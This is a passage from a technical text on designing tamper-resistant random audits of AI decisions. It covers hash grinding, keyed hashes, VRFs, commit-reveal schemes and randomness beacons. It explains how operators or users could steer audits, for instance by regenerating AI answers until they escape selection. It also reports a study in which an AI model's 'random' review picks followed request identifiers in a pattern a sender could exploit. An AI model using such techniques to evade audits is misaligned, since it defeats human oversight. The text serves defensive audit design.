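If a published rule combines the request only with values that are already public, the sender can work out before sending the request whether it will be selected. An applicant who has inflated her income could hash the completed form and, if the rule selects it, add a space after her street name and hash it again. The change gives an unrelated number and a new result. Steering means influencing which requests the rule selects by choosing or altering what it hashes. Grinding is steering by trying many variants and keeping one that gives the desired result.

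### The cost of steering

With a good hash function, the rule selects each new variant with probability p, whatever it did with the earlier ones. A sender who wants to avoid the audit succeeds on the first try with probability 1 − p, on the second with probability p(1 − p), on the third with probability p²(1 − p), and so on. The average number of tries is therefore

(1 − p) × (1 + 2p + 3p² + …) = 1/(1 − p)

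Exchanging p and 1 − p gives an average of 1/p tries for a sender who wants the rule to select the request.

| Audit rate p | Average tries to avoid selection | Average tries to force selection | Tries that force selection with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

At an audit rate of 0.001, 999 senders in 1,000 escape selection without changing anything, and the remaining one almost always escapes after a single change. If half of all requests are audited, a sender still needs only two tries on average to escape. Forcing selection takes more tries, but at a million hashes a second, 4,603 tries take about five milliseconds.

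An operator can benefit from steering records out of the sample or into it. If the lender's million decisions include 20,000 flawed ones, the rule selects about 20 of those, and the lender can get a sample without flaws by altering only those 20 records. Forcing records in helps under the smallest-hash method, where the sample always contains 1,000 files. The lender could keep altering 500 faultless applications until their hashes rank among the lowest. This takes about 2,000 tries for each application, or one second of computing in total. The 500 files displace half of those that would otherwise have been selected, including about ten of the 20 flawed decisions.

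### Goldberg and Rexford's definition of secure sampling

Goldberg and Rexford (2007), in *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, studied steering in network traffic. Customers whose internet provider bills them according to sampled packets have a reason to send packets that escape the sample. The owner of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, may want its packets to escape an intrusion detector, or may want the sampler to select all of them so that the measuring equipment fails under the load.

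Goldberg and Rexford call a sampling scheme secure if no sender can craft packets that the sampler selects with a probability other than p, whatever it selected before. They state this precisely as a game. In a training phase, the sender transmits any packets it likes and learns which ones the sampler selected. The record of these packets and results is the history H. The sender then produces one challenge packet d\*, which must differ from all the earlier ones. The scheme is secure if, for every sender with realistic computing power,

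|Pr[Samp(d\*) = 1 | H] − p| ≤ ε

where Samp(d\*) = 1 means that the sampler selects the packet and ε is negligibly small. Goldberg and Rexford also describe a weaker opponent, who can craft packets but never learns any results. Several common schemes fail even against this opponent.

A sender who knows the sampling period can evade periodic sampling. Suppose a sampler records traffic for a short interval at the same point in every period of T seconds, covering a fraction p of the time. The sender starts at a random moment and sends one packet every T seconds. With probability 1 − p, the first packet falls outside the sampled interval, and so do all the later ones. An AI operator that audits every 1,000th request has the same weakness if a user can count the requests.

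### Why a secret range is not enough

If the hash function is public, keeping secret which range of hash values leads to selection does not reliably prevent evasion. Suppose the secret range covers a fraction p = 2 percent of all possible values. The sender chooses another range of the same width at random and transmits only packets whose hashes fall inside it. Finding such a packet takes 50 tries on average, and at most 228 with 99 percent probability. The sender's range misses the secret one with probability 1 − 2p, or 96 percent, and the sampler then selects none of the sender's packets, however many there are.

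The attack makes the packets tend to be selected or skipped together, while the average probability of selection stays at about 2 percent for a randomly chosen range. A gang that submits 5,000 fraudulent applications could use the same attack against the lender's audit. An honest draw at a rate of 0.001 would select at least one of them with probability 99.3 percent. By grinding all 5,000 into one narrow range, which takes about five seconds of computing, the gang could cut that probability to at most 0.2 percent.

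A sender who learns the sampling results can do better still. Goldberg and Rexford consider a customer whose bill shows whether the provider sampled any of his packets that month. He tries a different range each month. The bill is zero unless his range overlaps the secret one, so he can gradually close in on it.

Engineers had noticed part of this problem by 2002. A message titled *attacks on trajectory sampling*, sent to the mailing list of the group drafting the packet-sampling standards, pointed out that moving the range from time to time would not separate packets with the same hash. It proposed hashing a secret seed together with each packet and leaving the range fixed. Without the seed, a sender can ensure that packets are all sampled or all skipped only by making them identical in every field that the rule hashes.

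### Why the keyed hash must be cryptographic

A secret key does not help if the hash function is too simple. Goldberg and Rexford demonstrate this with a simplified model of the CRC, a checksum that network equipment uses to detect transmission errors. In their model, the sampler treats the packet as a number d, divides it by a secret key k, and uses the remainder as the hash. Adding 1 to the packet adds 1 to its hash, except when the remainder wraps around to zero. A sender who does not know k can therefore transmit a run of consecutive numbers whose hashes all fall in a narrow range.

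If the sender also learns the sampler's results, he can recover the key. As d increases, the sampler alternates between ignoring long stretches of packets and selecting short ones, and the short stretches begin exactly k apart. With a 32-bit hash and a sampling rate of 1 percent, Goldberg and Rexford's search finds k and the selection range in 86 rounds of feedback. This would take about seven years if the feedback came from monthly bills, but less than two minutes if the sender could intercept the sampler's reports every second.

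Adding more secret numbers does not repair the scheme. Goldberg and Rexford also break the function ad + b mod k, in which a, b and k are all secret. If the sampler selects two packets, their hashes are close together, so adding the difference between the packets to any other packet barely changes its hash. The sender starts with a packet whose hash is far from the selection range and adds this difference repeatedly. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, he needs to observe about 300 results on average and can then craft 1,325 packets that all avoid selection.

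An operator might choose such a rule for convenience, such as auditing every application whose number ends in 417. Keeping 417 secret would protect the rule only until someone learned the number of one audited application.

### The case for a secret pseudorandom function

Goldberg and Rexford recommend a keyed hash that behaves as a pseudorandom function. They justify this by comparing two versions of their game. In one, the sampler selects each packet independently with probability p, so no sender can steer it. In the other, the sampler uses the keyed hash.

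No sender can steer the keyed version as long as the key stays secret and every packet is new. If a sender could, we could test whether an unknown function was the keyed hash or truly random by checking whether that sender could steer it. But by definition, no practical computation can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one without the key. The selection range can be public, because the argument does not depend on hiding it.

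In this argument, only the sender might cheat, and the sampler is honest. In an AI audit, the operator might cheat too, so a secret key protects the audit only while the operator does not have it.

The argument also leaves out repeated packets. A keyed hash always gives the same packet the same result, so a sender who learns that one packet escaped can send it again, which Goldberg and Rexford call a replay attack. A sender who learns nothing can still send many identical packets, which will all escape together with probability 1 − p. Giving every packet a unique label on arrival would prevent this, but the equipment they studied was not allowed to modify traffic. An AI operator can easily number incoming requests.

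Where labels are impossible, the sampler can change its key whenever information about past results may have leaked. A packet that escaped selection under the old key is then selected with probability p under the new one. Goldberg and Rexford also advise encrypting the sampler's reports, padding them to the same length and sending them at fixed intervals, because the timing or size of a report can reveal which packets the sampler chose. Duffield and colleagues included much of this in the 2009 framework for packet sampling, and Goldberg contributed to its section on hash-based selection. The framework requires operators to change the secret parameters regularly and recommends random initial values, since an attacker could guess a factory setting.

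### When the sender can see the sample grow

Even if nobody can steer individual requests, a sender who learns each result immediately can make the sample unrepresentative. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) explains the attack. Suppose a gang submits loan applications one at a time, each asking for more than every application already selected and less than every application passed over. Every application has the same probability of selection, but the final sample consists of exactly the smallest loans.

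The gang needs ever finer differences between loan amounts, so it would soon need fractions of a cent. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer, 2019) proves that a larger sample restores accuracy. The required size grows with log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of subgroups whose shares the sample has to reflect and ε is the permitted error. An auditor who wants only the overall share of flawed decisions therefore needs far fewer files than one who wants accurate figures for every range of loan amounts. Keeping the results secret until all the applications are in prevents the attack altogether.

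### Who controls each input

Several fields could represent the request in the hash, and for each of them the user, the operator or both have some control.

If the rule hashes the user's text, the user can steer selection by varying the text without changing its meaning. Ten places where either one or two spaces would look normal give 1,024 versions. If the rule selects one decision in 1,000, the user has a 64 percent chance that at least one of those versions will be selected. Twenty places give about a million versions. The user can also add invisible characters or change the metadata of an attached photograph. Converting the text to a standard form before hashing, with single spaces and no metadata, removes some of this freedom, but the user can still swap synonyms.

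Hashing only part of the text makes the rule easier to evade. Goldberg and Rexford warn that a sender can then reuse a hashed part that is known to escape sampling and put the real message in the rest. If the rule hashes a user's question but not the attached document, a user who finds one version of "Summarise the attached file" that escapes can reuse it with any number of documents. The operator can also influence which cases are sampled, since it stores the text and could alter a space before hashing it. The user can prove this only if she has a receipt for the original.

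The operator usually assigns the request number. If the numbers run in sequence and the operator knows the selection value, it can work out in advance that the rule will select, for example, number 417,203. It can then briefly hold back a doubtful application and give that number to a harmless one. But it can use each number only once, and a skipped number leaves a visible gap. Random identifiers give the operator more freedom, because it can keep generating new ones for an application until it gets one the rule won't select.

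A user who supplies the identifier may be able to steer the sampling without computing any hashes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, gives all records of a request the same trace ID as it passes through different servers. Under the rule in OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a server sampling at rate p can keep a record if the last 56 bits of the trace ID, read as a number, are at least (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶. The rule uses no secret key because it is meant to save storage rather than catch cheats. Under W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for passing on these IDs, the ID arrives with the incoming request. An outside caller could end the ID with 14 hexadecimal zeros and avoid being sampled at any rate below 100 percent, unless the server replaced the ID. Callers can also mark a request for recording, but the standard makes the mark only a recommendation to servers,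 partly because of "trust and abuse".

AI models can show the same pattern when asked to do the sampling themselves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to choose about 1 percent of customer requests at random for human review. In one test with 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of the 18 whose identifiers were in the lowest 1 percent of possible values, and none of the other 990. Its 1.7 percent rate might not have aroused suspicion, but a sender who knew the pattern and controlled the identifiers could have avoided review. In an earlier test, the other three models picked too few requests, between zero and four of 1,008.

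The choice also depended on the identifier's format. UUIDv7, a common type, begins with its creation time, so current ones all fall about 0.6 percent of the way through the range of possible values. GPT-6 Sol sent 37 of 48 requests with such identifiers to review when the target was 1 percent, and none when it was 0.5 percent. When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. The researchers recommend generating the random number in trusted code, and suggest that the code could also make the selection.

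The operator's server records the timestamp, although the user can choose when to send the request. A millisecond clock provides 1,000 different inputs every second. At an audit rate of 0.001, the operator can usually avoid an audit by delaying a request one millisecond, or force one with a delay of about a second on average. Users would not notice either delay. A clock that counts only minutes leaves less room for this, but gives every request within the same minute the same timestamp.

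**The system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before each user's request. The operator writes it and users generally cannot see it, so the operator could grind by changing a meaningless version number at the end. The operator can give up this freedom by committing to the prompt before it takes effect. The auditor can then check the prompt when reading a selected request, so the rule does not need to hash it.

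The **session identifier** marks the requests that belong to one conversation. The operator's software normally generates it at random and could generate another, which would change the rule's result. A user who can predict that result can open new conversations until she gets one that the rule won't select for audit. If the rule hashes only the session identifier, it won't select any of her requests in that conversation.

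Whoever chooses the **salt**, a random number included in the hash, can try many values until one gives the result they want, without changing the request. Nobody can tell from the final salt how many others were tried. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for checking that a company trained a customer's model as agreed, lets the company choose a 256-bit salt for the record of each training step. This is safe because the auditor makes its random draw only after the company has sealed all the records. A rule without such a delay could require the operator to compute each salt from the request number and a secret key it committed to beforehand, so that the operator can't choose the salt.

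### Hashing the AI system's answer

The answer is the most dangerous input to hash if the operator already knows the selection value, because the operator can read the answer before deciding whether to steer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. The operator can generate an answer and apply the rule to it. If the rule selects an answer that looks bad, the operator can discard it and generate another, which avoids selection with probability 1 − p.

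Only about 20 extra runs a month would remove nearly all of the lender's flawed decisions from the sample, while leaving about 19,980 other flawed decisions uncorrected. Unlike a plain "approved" or "declined", the explanation that accompanies it can vary in this way.

Hashing the answer is safe when the selection value appears only after the operator can no longer change the answer. The Open Inference Market can hash a receipt that covers the output because the random value appears only after the deadline for logging the receipt. A worker could generate ten outputs, but it would not know before the deadline which of them would escape an audit. Lin and Zhang also close the loophole of dropping an awkward receipt. A job without a receipt goes to a process for aborted or disputed jobs, rather than counting as one that the rule did not select.

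*OVIG* (2026), another design for checking AI training, follows the same order, drawing its sample with a public value that becomes available only after the provider has posted its commitments. The answer is then a useful input because it ties the selection to the exact answer on record. A provider could still grind by registering many versions of a whole dataset and keeping the one with the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by requiring a name agreed in advance.

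### Identical requests

If 5,000 people ask a chatbot the same question and the rule hashes only the text, it selects either all of their requests or none. At a rate of 0.001, it selects five on average, but the auditor has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing none and a 0.1 percent chance of seeing all 5,000. If the hash also includes each request's serial number, the rule has a 99.3 percent chance of selecting at least one.

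Serial numbers also stop users from replaying a request they know escapes review, but they give a user who wants a review a new chance with each submission. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, she would need 1,000 submissions on average. The operator can count and limit these submissions, whereas it cannot see her trying out variants of a request on her own computer.

### What counts as one request

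The chance of an audit also depends on how the user or the operator divides up the work. Suppose an AI system completes a task in 50 separate requests and the audit rate is 0.01. The probability that the rule selects at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

or 39.5 percent. If the operator packs the whole task into one request, the probability is 1 percent. The auditor reads the same amount on average, because she sees the whole task rarely instead of seeing fragments often. But an operator that can choose the packaging afterwards could combine 50 doubtful decisions into one request and leave the harmless ones separate.

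Neither unit suits every purpose. A single request is enough for checking a loan decision, but it may reveal little about an AI agent that does harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. OpenTelemetry has a similar problem, since sampling each server's work separately would leave fragments that are hard to interpret. Servers can keep or drop a whole trace together by basing the sampling decision on the shared trace ID.

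An auditor can also sample individual requests and then open the whole conversation containing each one. Long conversations are then more likely to be selected. At a rate of 0.01, a conversation of 50 requests is almost 40 times as likely to enter the audit as one with a single request, and the auditor has to correct for this when estimating how common a flaw is. In either case, the operator has to publish in advance the rule for when a conversation ends, for example after 30 minutes without a message. Otherwise, the operator could split or join conversations after learning the sampling result.

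### Criteria for a good input

For network packets, Zseby, Molina and colleagues (2009), in *Sampling and Filtering Techniques for IP Packet Selection*, ask for input fields that are "invariant on the path" and "variable among packets". An AI audit needs the same two properties and some protection against steering:

- The user, the operator and the auditor can all obtain exactly the same bytes.
- No two requests have the same input, even if their text is identical.
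- The input covers everything the user sent, so nobody can reuse a part that escapes and change the rest.
- Nobody can change the input after learning the selection value, or learn the value while the input is still open to change.
- The user holds evidence of the input, so the operator cannot replace it later.

A receipt issued on arrival can meet these criteria. The operator gives the request the next number in an unbroken sequence, hashes the text exactly as received, and immediately sends the user a signed statement containing the number and the hash. The rule then hashes this statement together with a selection value that neither the operator nor the user knows yet. The rule's input should exclude the signature, because some signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same statement, and the operator could grind those too.

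## Where the unpredictable value comes from

A selection value protects the audit only if nobody who wants to steer the sample can learn it early enough to do so. The value can come from the auditor, the operator, both together, or a public service. These sources differ in who learns the value first and who can refuse to reveal it.

### A secret key held by the auditor

An auditor can supply the value alone, in four steps:

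1. Before March begins, the auditor generates a random 256-bit key and publishes its hash. This commitment needs no salt, because nobody can guess a key of that length.
2. The lender decides March's applications and issues receipts without knowing the key.
3. At the end of the month, the lender commits to its list of receipts and decisions.
4. The auditor releases the key. Anyone with the list can check the key against the published hash, compute the keyed hash of every receipt and see which files the rule selects.

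*Electronic Lottery Tickets as Micropayments* (Rivest, 1997) uses the same method to pay for web pages. A customer who owes a vendor one cent hands over a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10. The vendor first picks a long secret number and sends the customer its hash. The customer then writes three digits on the ticket and signs it, and the ticket wins if the number ends in those digits. The hash prevents the vendor from changing the number later and gives the customer no useful information about its last digits.

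The auditor has to release the key, not just a list of selected files. With only a list, the lender could not tell whether the auditor had followed the rule or picked the files that looked worst.

The auditor keeps some influence over the sample. If the rule hashes only application numbers, an auditor who wants to see application 417,203 can try keys until one selects it, then commit to that key. Hashing the receipts prevents this, because the receipts depend on texts the auditor cannot foresee. Once the lender's list is in, an auditor who wants to protect a client can also claim to have lost the key. A sealed copy of the key at the regulator would remove that excuse.

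Using a single key for the whole month also means that one leak exposes the whole month. *Method and system for micropayment transactions* (Micali and Rivest, 2015), a patent that goes back to filings in 2001, describes a chain of hashes that limits the damage. In an audit, the auditor would pick a random value w₃₁, hash it to get w₃₀, hash that to get w₂₉, and continue down to w₀, which the auditor would publish. At the end of 1 March the auditor releases w₁, and anyone can confirm that its hash is w₀. The next evening the auditor releases w₂, whose hash is w₁. Nobody can compute tomorrow's value from today's, because that would mean running the hash function backwards. If the auditor misses a day, anyone can recover the missing value by hashing the next one. However, a thief who steals w₃₁ can compute the other 30 daily values the same way.

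The patent also describes a method that uses no key. The merchant sorts its payments into lists and sends the bank a hash of each list, and the bank then tells the merchant which lists to open. An auditor using this method could choose freely after the lender had committed, but the lender could cheat in a new way, by grouping flawed decisions together. If it sorted its million applications into 1,000 lists of 1,000, it could put all 20,000 flawed decisions into 20 of them, and an auditor who opened one list at random would find no flaws 98 percent of the time.

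### Micali and Rivest's payment scheme

Rivest's vendor had to send a hash before the customer could pay. *Micropayments Revisited* (Micali and Rivest, 2002) presents schemes that cut banks' processing costs by several orders of magnitude, and the simplest of them also removes this exchange. The unpredictable value is the merchant's own digital signature. The patent gives the steps:

1. The user writes a record T of the purchase, with details such as the amount, the date and the parties, and signs it. The signed record is the cheque C.
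2. The merchant checks the user's signature and then signs the cheque with its own private key. The result is SIG_M(C).
3. A public function F turns the merchant's signature into a number between 0 and 1. It can simply put "0." in front of the signature's bits, so that 011 becomes the binary fraction 0.011, or 3/8.
4. The cheque is payable if F(SIG_M(C)) < s, where s is the selection rate.
5. If the cheque is not payable, the merchant throws it away and still delivers the goods. If it is payable, the merchant sends it to the bank together with SIG_M(C). The bank checks both signatures, repeats the test and pays 1/s times the cheque's face value.

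With one-cent cheques and s = 1/1,000, a payable cheque is worth $10. A merchant who receives 1,000 cheques can expect one payment of $10, their total value. The bank handles one transaction instead of 1,000, which matters because a card payment then cost about 25 cents to process. The user cannot write cheques that escape payment, because computing SIG_M(C) requires the merchant's private key. The merchant has the key but does not write the cheques.

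In a talk with the same title, Rivest and Micali (2002) pointed out that an unlucky user might pay $20 for the first two cents of purchases. To prevent this, they proposed numbering each user's cheques and charging the user one cent for each cheque since the last payable one. If the first payable cheque is number 3, the user pays three cents, the merchant still receives $10, and the bank covers the difference.

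This protects users but gives them no reason to keep the merchant honest. *Micropayments, redux* (Stiglic, 2002), an attendee's summary of the talk, noted that merchants might work with users to produce more payable cheques, since the users had nothing to lose. The bank could expel merchants whose cheques were payable too often. An auditor can likewise compare the share of decisions selected with the audit rate, but this will not expose an operator that swaps flawed files for the same number of clean ones.

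### Why the signature must be unique

Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into every signature, so one message can have many valid signatures. A merchant using such a scheme could grind, signing the same one-cent cheque repeatedly until it became payable for $10. A lender could likewise keep signing the same file until it got a signature that kept the file out of an audit.

Micali and Rivest therefore prefer a deterministic scheme, which always gives the same signature for the same message. But the bank sees only the signature and cannot tell how the merchant produced it. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is deterministic when the signer runs the standard software, but a signer who modifies the software can produce other signatures on the same message that also pass the check. The payment rule needs a scheme in which only one signature per message can pass.

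A verifiable random function (VRF) gives an equivalent guarantee. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, an internet technical specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. The holder of the secret key computes an output and a proof from an input. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that the output is correct for that input.

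One of the specification's two constructions closely resembles Micali and Rivest's scheme. It uses RSA, an older and widely used signature method, to produce a deterministic signature. That signature is the proof, and its hash is the output.

The other construction uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the product. The key holder has a secret number x and publishes the point Y = xB, where B is a standard point. To process an input, the key holder hashes it to a point H and computes Γ = xH. The output is a hash of Γ.

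The key holder then has to show, without revealing x, that the same x produced both Y and Γ:

1. The key holder picks a one-time secret number k and hashes the points Y, H, Γ, kB and kH together to get a number c.
2. The key holder computes z = k + cx. The proof consists of Γ, c and z.
3. The verifier computes zB − cY and zH − cΓ. If the key holder was honest, the terms containing x cancel and leave kB and kH, so hashing the five points gives c again.

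Changing k changes the proof but not Γ, which determines the output, so the key holder cannot get a different output by making more proofs.

In the RSA version, a key holder who creates a malformed key may be able to prove two different outputs for the same input. Goldberg and colleagues call this weaker guarantee "trusted uniqueness" and forbid using the RSA version where an adversary could create the keys. An operator under audit normally creates its own keys, so it should use the elliptic-curve version. Its output stays unique even under a maliciously chosen key, as long as the verifier takes the curve and the point B from the specification, not the operator.

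### When the signer is the party under audit

Micali and Rivest's merchant wants its cheques selected and would lose $10 by throwing away a payable one, so the bank needs no evidence about the cheques it never sees. An audited operator usually wants its decisions left out. A lender, for example, loses nothing by hiding a selected application, and outsiders cannot compute the lender's signature to detect the omission. The lender must therefore supply a proof for every application, selected or not. With one of the specification's standard curves, each proof takes 80 bytes, so the proofs for a million applications take 80 megabytes.

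The merchant's signature was also unpredictable only to the user. A lender can compute its own VRF output as soon as an application arrives, so before it makes a decision, it knows whether the auditor will see that decision. A better VRF would not help, because whoever holds the secret key can always compute the output.

The lender can still choose a convenient key, because uniqueness guarantees one output per input only for a given key. If the inputs are serial numbers, the lender can try out keys before publishing one and keep a key that selects none of the numbers it wants left out of the audit. It should therefore publish its key well before the audit period, and the rule should hash receipts that contain the applicants' own text.

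Micali and Rivest also offer a variant that needs fewer signatures because the merchant signs only the date. A cheque is then payable if, for example, ten chosen bits of the cheque match ten bits of that day's signature, which happens once in 1,024 cheques. In an audit, this would replace a million proofs with one signature a day, and anyone could recompute the selection after the lender published that signature. But the lender could compute all of March's signatures in February. It would also have to keep each signature secret until the day ended, since an applicant who learned it could write applications that escape the audit.

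### A value from both sides

Two parties who distrust each other can each supply half of the value. Pass and shelat (2015), in *Micropayments for Decentralized Currencies*, use this method for small payments in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin:

1. The merchant picks a random 128-bit number r₁ and sends the user a commitment to it.
2. The user picks a random number r₂ and signs it together with the commitment and the merchant's payment address.
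3. The merchant opens the commitment. The two numbers combine into r₁ ⊕ r₂, and the merchant wins if the result begins with the digits 00, which has a probability of 1/100.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If r₁ is 1011 and r₂ is 0110, then r₁ ⊕ r₂ is 1101. If one party picks its number at random and the other chooses without knowing it, every result is equally likely. The user cannot adapt r₂ to r₁ because the commitment hides r₁, and the merchant cannot change r₁ after seeing r₂ because the commitment would no longer match. Pass and shelat conclude that neither side can shift the odds by more than a negligible amount.

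In an audit, the auditor should take the merchant's role and commit first. The lender then sends r₂ openly. The auditor learns the result immediately, and the lender learns it only when the auditor opens the commitment. If the lender committed first instead, it would learn the result before the auditor.

The two sides don't have to repeat the exchange for every request. Stiglic describes a version of Rivest's lottery tickets in which the user and the merchant each prepare a chain of hashes and exchange the starting values once. They use one value from each chain per payment, and the payment wins if the last three digits of the two values match.

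### The last-revealer problem

The same idea extends to larger groups. Every member commits to a random number, then everyone reveals their number, and the result combines all the numbers. But the last member to reveal already knows all the other numbers, so it can compute the result before revealing its own. It cannot change its number, but it can refuse to reveal it.

The group then has to start again or go on without the missing number, and either way the member who refused gets a second draw. In Karamuk and colleagues' example, with ten bad items among 1,000, rejecting one draw would raise the data holder's chance of a clean sample from 35 to 57 percent.

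Penalties limit the number of refusals. Oasis, a blockchain network, runs a beacon of this kind. When a participant fails to commit or to reveal, the round fails, and the network disqualifies that participant before starting again. Someone who controls five participants could still reject five draws. A two-party audit can't disqualify the operator and continue, but its rules can count a refusal to reveal as a failed audit. Pass and shelat's merchant needs no such penalty, because it would only forfeit the prize by refusing to open the commitment.

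Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, has the same problem with its random value, RANDAO. The network divides time into epochs of 32 slots and assigns each slot to a validator, a participant who has put down a deposit. The validator proposes a block of transactions that includes its signature on the epoch number. The network hashes this signature and XORs the hash with the running random value. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message, so the validator cannot choose its contribution. But it can skip its block, which leaves the random value unchanged.

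A validator that skips its block loses the reward for it. The validator in the last slot can compare the final value with and without its contribution and pick the one it prefers. Someone who controls the last k slots of the epoch can choose among 2ᵏ values. In the example above, controlling two slots, and so having four values to choose from, would raise the data holder's chance of a clean sample to 82 percent. A party with 10 percent of the validators holds the last slot in about one epoch in ten and the last two in about one in a hundred. A lender without any validators could pay the validator in the last slot to skip its block. RANDAO is therefore a poor source for an audit whose result is worth more than a few block rewards.

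### Randomness beacons

The computer scientist Michael Rabin defined randomness beacons in 1983. *Breeding unicorns* (Dharanikota, 2020) explains that a beacon's numbers need not be better than those a computer can generate. The advantage is that people who do not trust each other can all use the same number. Rivest's 1997 paper suggested using the next Massachusetts state lottery draw as a beacon.

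NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a serial number, a time stamp and a signature, and includes the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not rewrite an old value without detection. But one organisation produces every value, so a dishonest employee could leak a value before its release or replace it with a more convenient one.

The organisations that run drand produce each value jointly with a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of them to take part. During setup, their computers, called nodes, jointly create a public key and a private key. Each node holds a share of the private key, and no node ever knows the whole key.

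Suppose, for example, that the threshold is two and the private key is a number x. The shares lie on a straight line that starts at x, so node 1 holds x + a, node 2 holds x + 2a and node 3 holds x + 3a, where nobody knows a. One share does not reveal x, but any two determine the line and therefore x. For nodes 1 and 2, 2(x + a) − (x + 2a) = x, and for nodes 2 and 3, 3(x + 2a) − 2(x + 3a) = x. With a higher threshold, the shares lie on a curve that takes more points to determine.

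The nodes never compute x. drand uses BLS (Boneh, Lynn and Shacham) signatures, in which the signature on a message is x times a point H that depends on the message. Each node multiplies H by its own share and publishes the product. Twice node 1's product minus node 2's is xH, the group's signature. Anyone can check the signature with the group's public key, and the signature's hash is the random value.

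Any two of the three nodes produce the same xH, so this beacon has no last revealer, and a node can't change the value by refusing to take part. drand requires a threshold of more than half the nodes. In a network of 21 nodes with a threshold of 11, ten nodes could fail or refuse without affecting the result.

Eleven dishonest nodes could predict the beacon's values as well as disrupt it. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls more than the threshold knows the random values in advance. In quicknet, the drand network that NoCherry uses, the nodes sign only the round number. The value for 12:05 on 1 April is therefore determined months earlier, and enough colluding nodes could compute it and sell it to the lender. They could not change it, because each round has only one valid signature.

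A beacon's value belongs to everybody, so each audit must derive its own seed from it. Karamuk and colleagues follow a construction that NIST describes for this purpose:

seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

S is a statement containing the rule and a commitment to the lender's records, and R is a beacon value. Two lenders that use the same R get unrelated samples, and neither can pass off a draw made for one list as the draw for another. The lender must publish S before R appears, because a lender that already knew R could try many versions of S until one produced a sample it liked.

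The lender must also be unable to choose the round. In NoCherry, the lender names the current round a in its signed commitment, and independent servers record when the commitment arrives. Every server uses the beacon value from round a + 2 and rejects any commitment that arrives less than about a second before that round is due. If each server instead used the next beacon value after the commitment arrived, a one-second difference in arrival times would lead them to different rounds in a third of cases, and the lender could then choose between two draws. Karamuk and colleagues tested NoCherry's rule with three servers and 630 commitments, many of which they delayed on purpose. The servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions and never used different rounds for the same commitment.

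### Combining and comparing the sources

An auditor can hash a committed key together with a beacon value. Colluding beacon nodes then cannot predict the selection without the key, and the auditor cannot choose a key to get a preferred selection without knowing the beacon value. The auditor could still refuse to release the key after seeing the result, so the sealed copy at the regulator remains useful.

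The table assumes that the operator has committed to its records before it learns the selection value, except where it produces that value itself.

| Source | Who can predict selection before the answer | Who can steer it | Who can verify it afterwards | Who must not collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's committed key | The auditor | The auditor, by trying keys against predictable inputs or refusing to release the key | Anyone with the records, once the auditor releases the key | The auditor with the operator or a user |
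| Operator's unique signature or VRF | The operator | The operator, through its choice of key and any inputs it controls | Anyone with the inputs, the public key and a proof for every request | The operator with users; the operator must also not exploit what it knows |
| Value from both sides, auditor commits first | The auditor, if the operator has already sent its number | Neither side alone, but the auditor can refuse to reveal | Anyone with the records, both numbers and the opened commitment | The auditor with the operator |
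| Beacon run by one organisation, value issued after the answer | The beacon's operator | The beacon's operator | Anyone with the records can repeat the draw, but not check how the beacon made the value | The beacon's operator with the audited operator |
| Threshold beacon such as drand, value issued after the answer | Nobody, unless a threshold of nodes colludes | Nobody can change the value, but a colluding threshold can leak or withhold it | Anyone with the records and the group's public key | A threshold of nodes with the operator |
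| RANDAO, value issued after the answer | Nobody, unless the remaining validators in the epoch collude | The validators in the last slots, by skipping blocks | Anyone with the records and the blockchain | The last validators with the operator |

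## When the operator learns that a request is selected

Even if the lender's records are complete and nobody has steered the draw, the sample can mislead if the lender learns which applications the rule has selected before it decides them. The lender can then send those applications to a better model or a human underwriter and leave the rest to its usual system. At an audit rate of 0.001, one employee can handle the selected applications. If the employee corrects nine flaws in ten, the auditor finds about two flawed decisions instead of 20 and estimates that 0.2 percent of all decisions are flawed, when the true figure is still 2 percent. Recomputing the draw or checking the files against the lender's commitments will not reveal the problem.

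Air pollution monitoring in the United States is an example of checks whose dates are known in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. On monitored days, cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less, which suggests that local governments contributed to the gap.

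The agency had chosen a fixed cycle partly because random dates cost more to administer. But random dates would not help if polluters learned each date in time to cut back. An AI operator can similarly adjust its answer to a request if it can work out, before answering, whether the rule selects that request.

### Letting later packets choose the sample

Network engineers tackled this problem first. Internet providers promise their customers limits on how many packets they lose and how long they delay the rest. To prove it keeps this promise, a provider could report when a sample of packets entered and left its network. Neighbouring networks record the same packets, so false reports are risky. But if the provider can apply the sampling rule as each packet arrives, it can send the sampled packets along its fastest route and report their times truthfully.

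Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla (2010), in *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements*, proposed a rule that depends on packets that have not arrived yet. Each router at the edge of a network follows these steps:

1. It stores a short record of every packet, with the packet's hash, path and arrival time, in a buffer that holds the latest β records.
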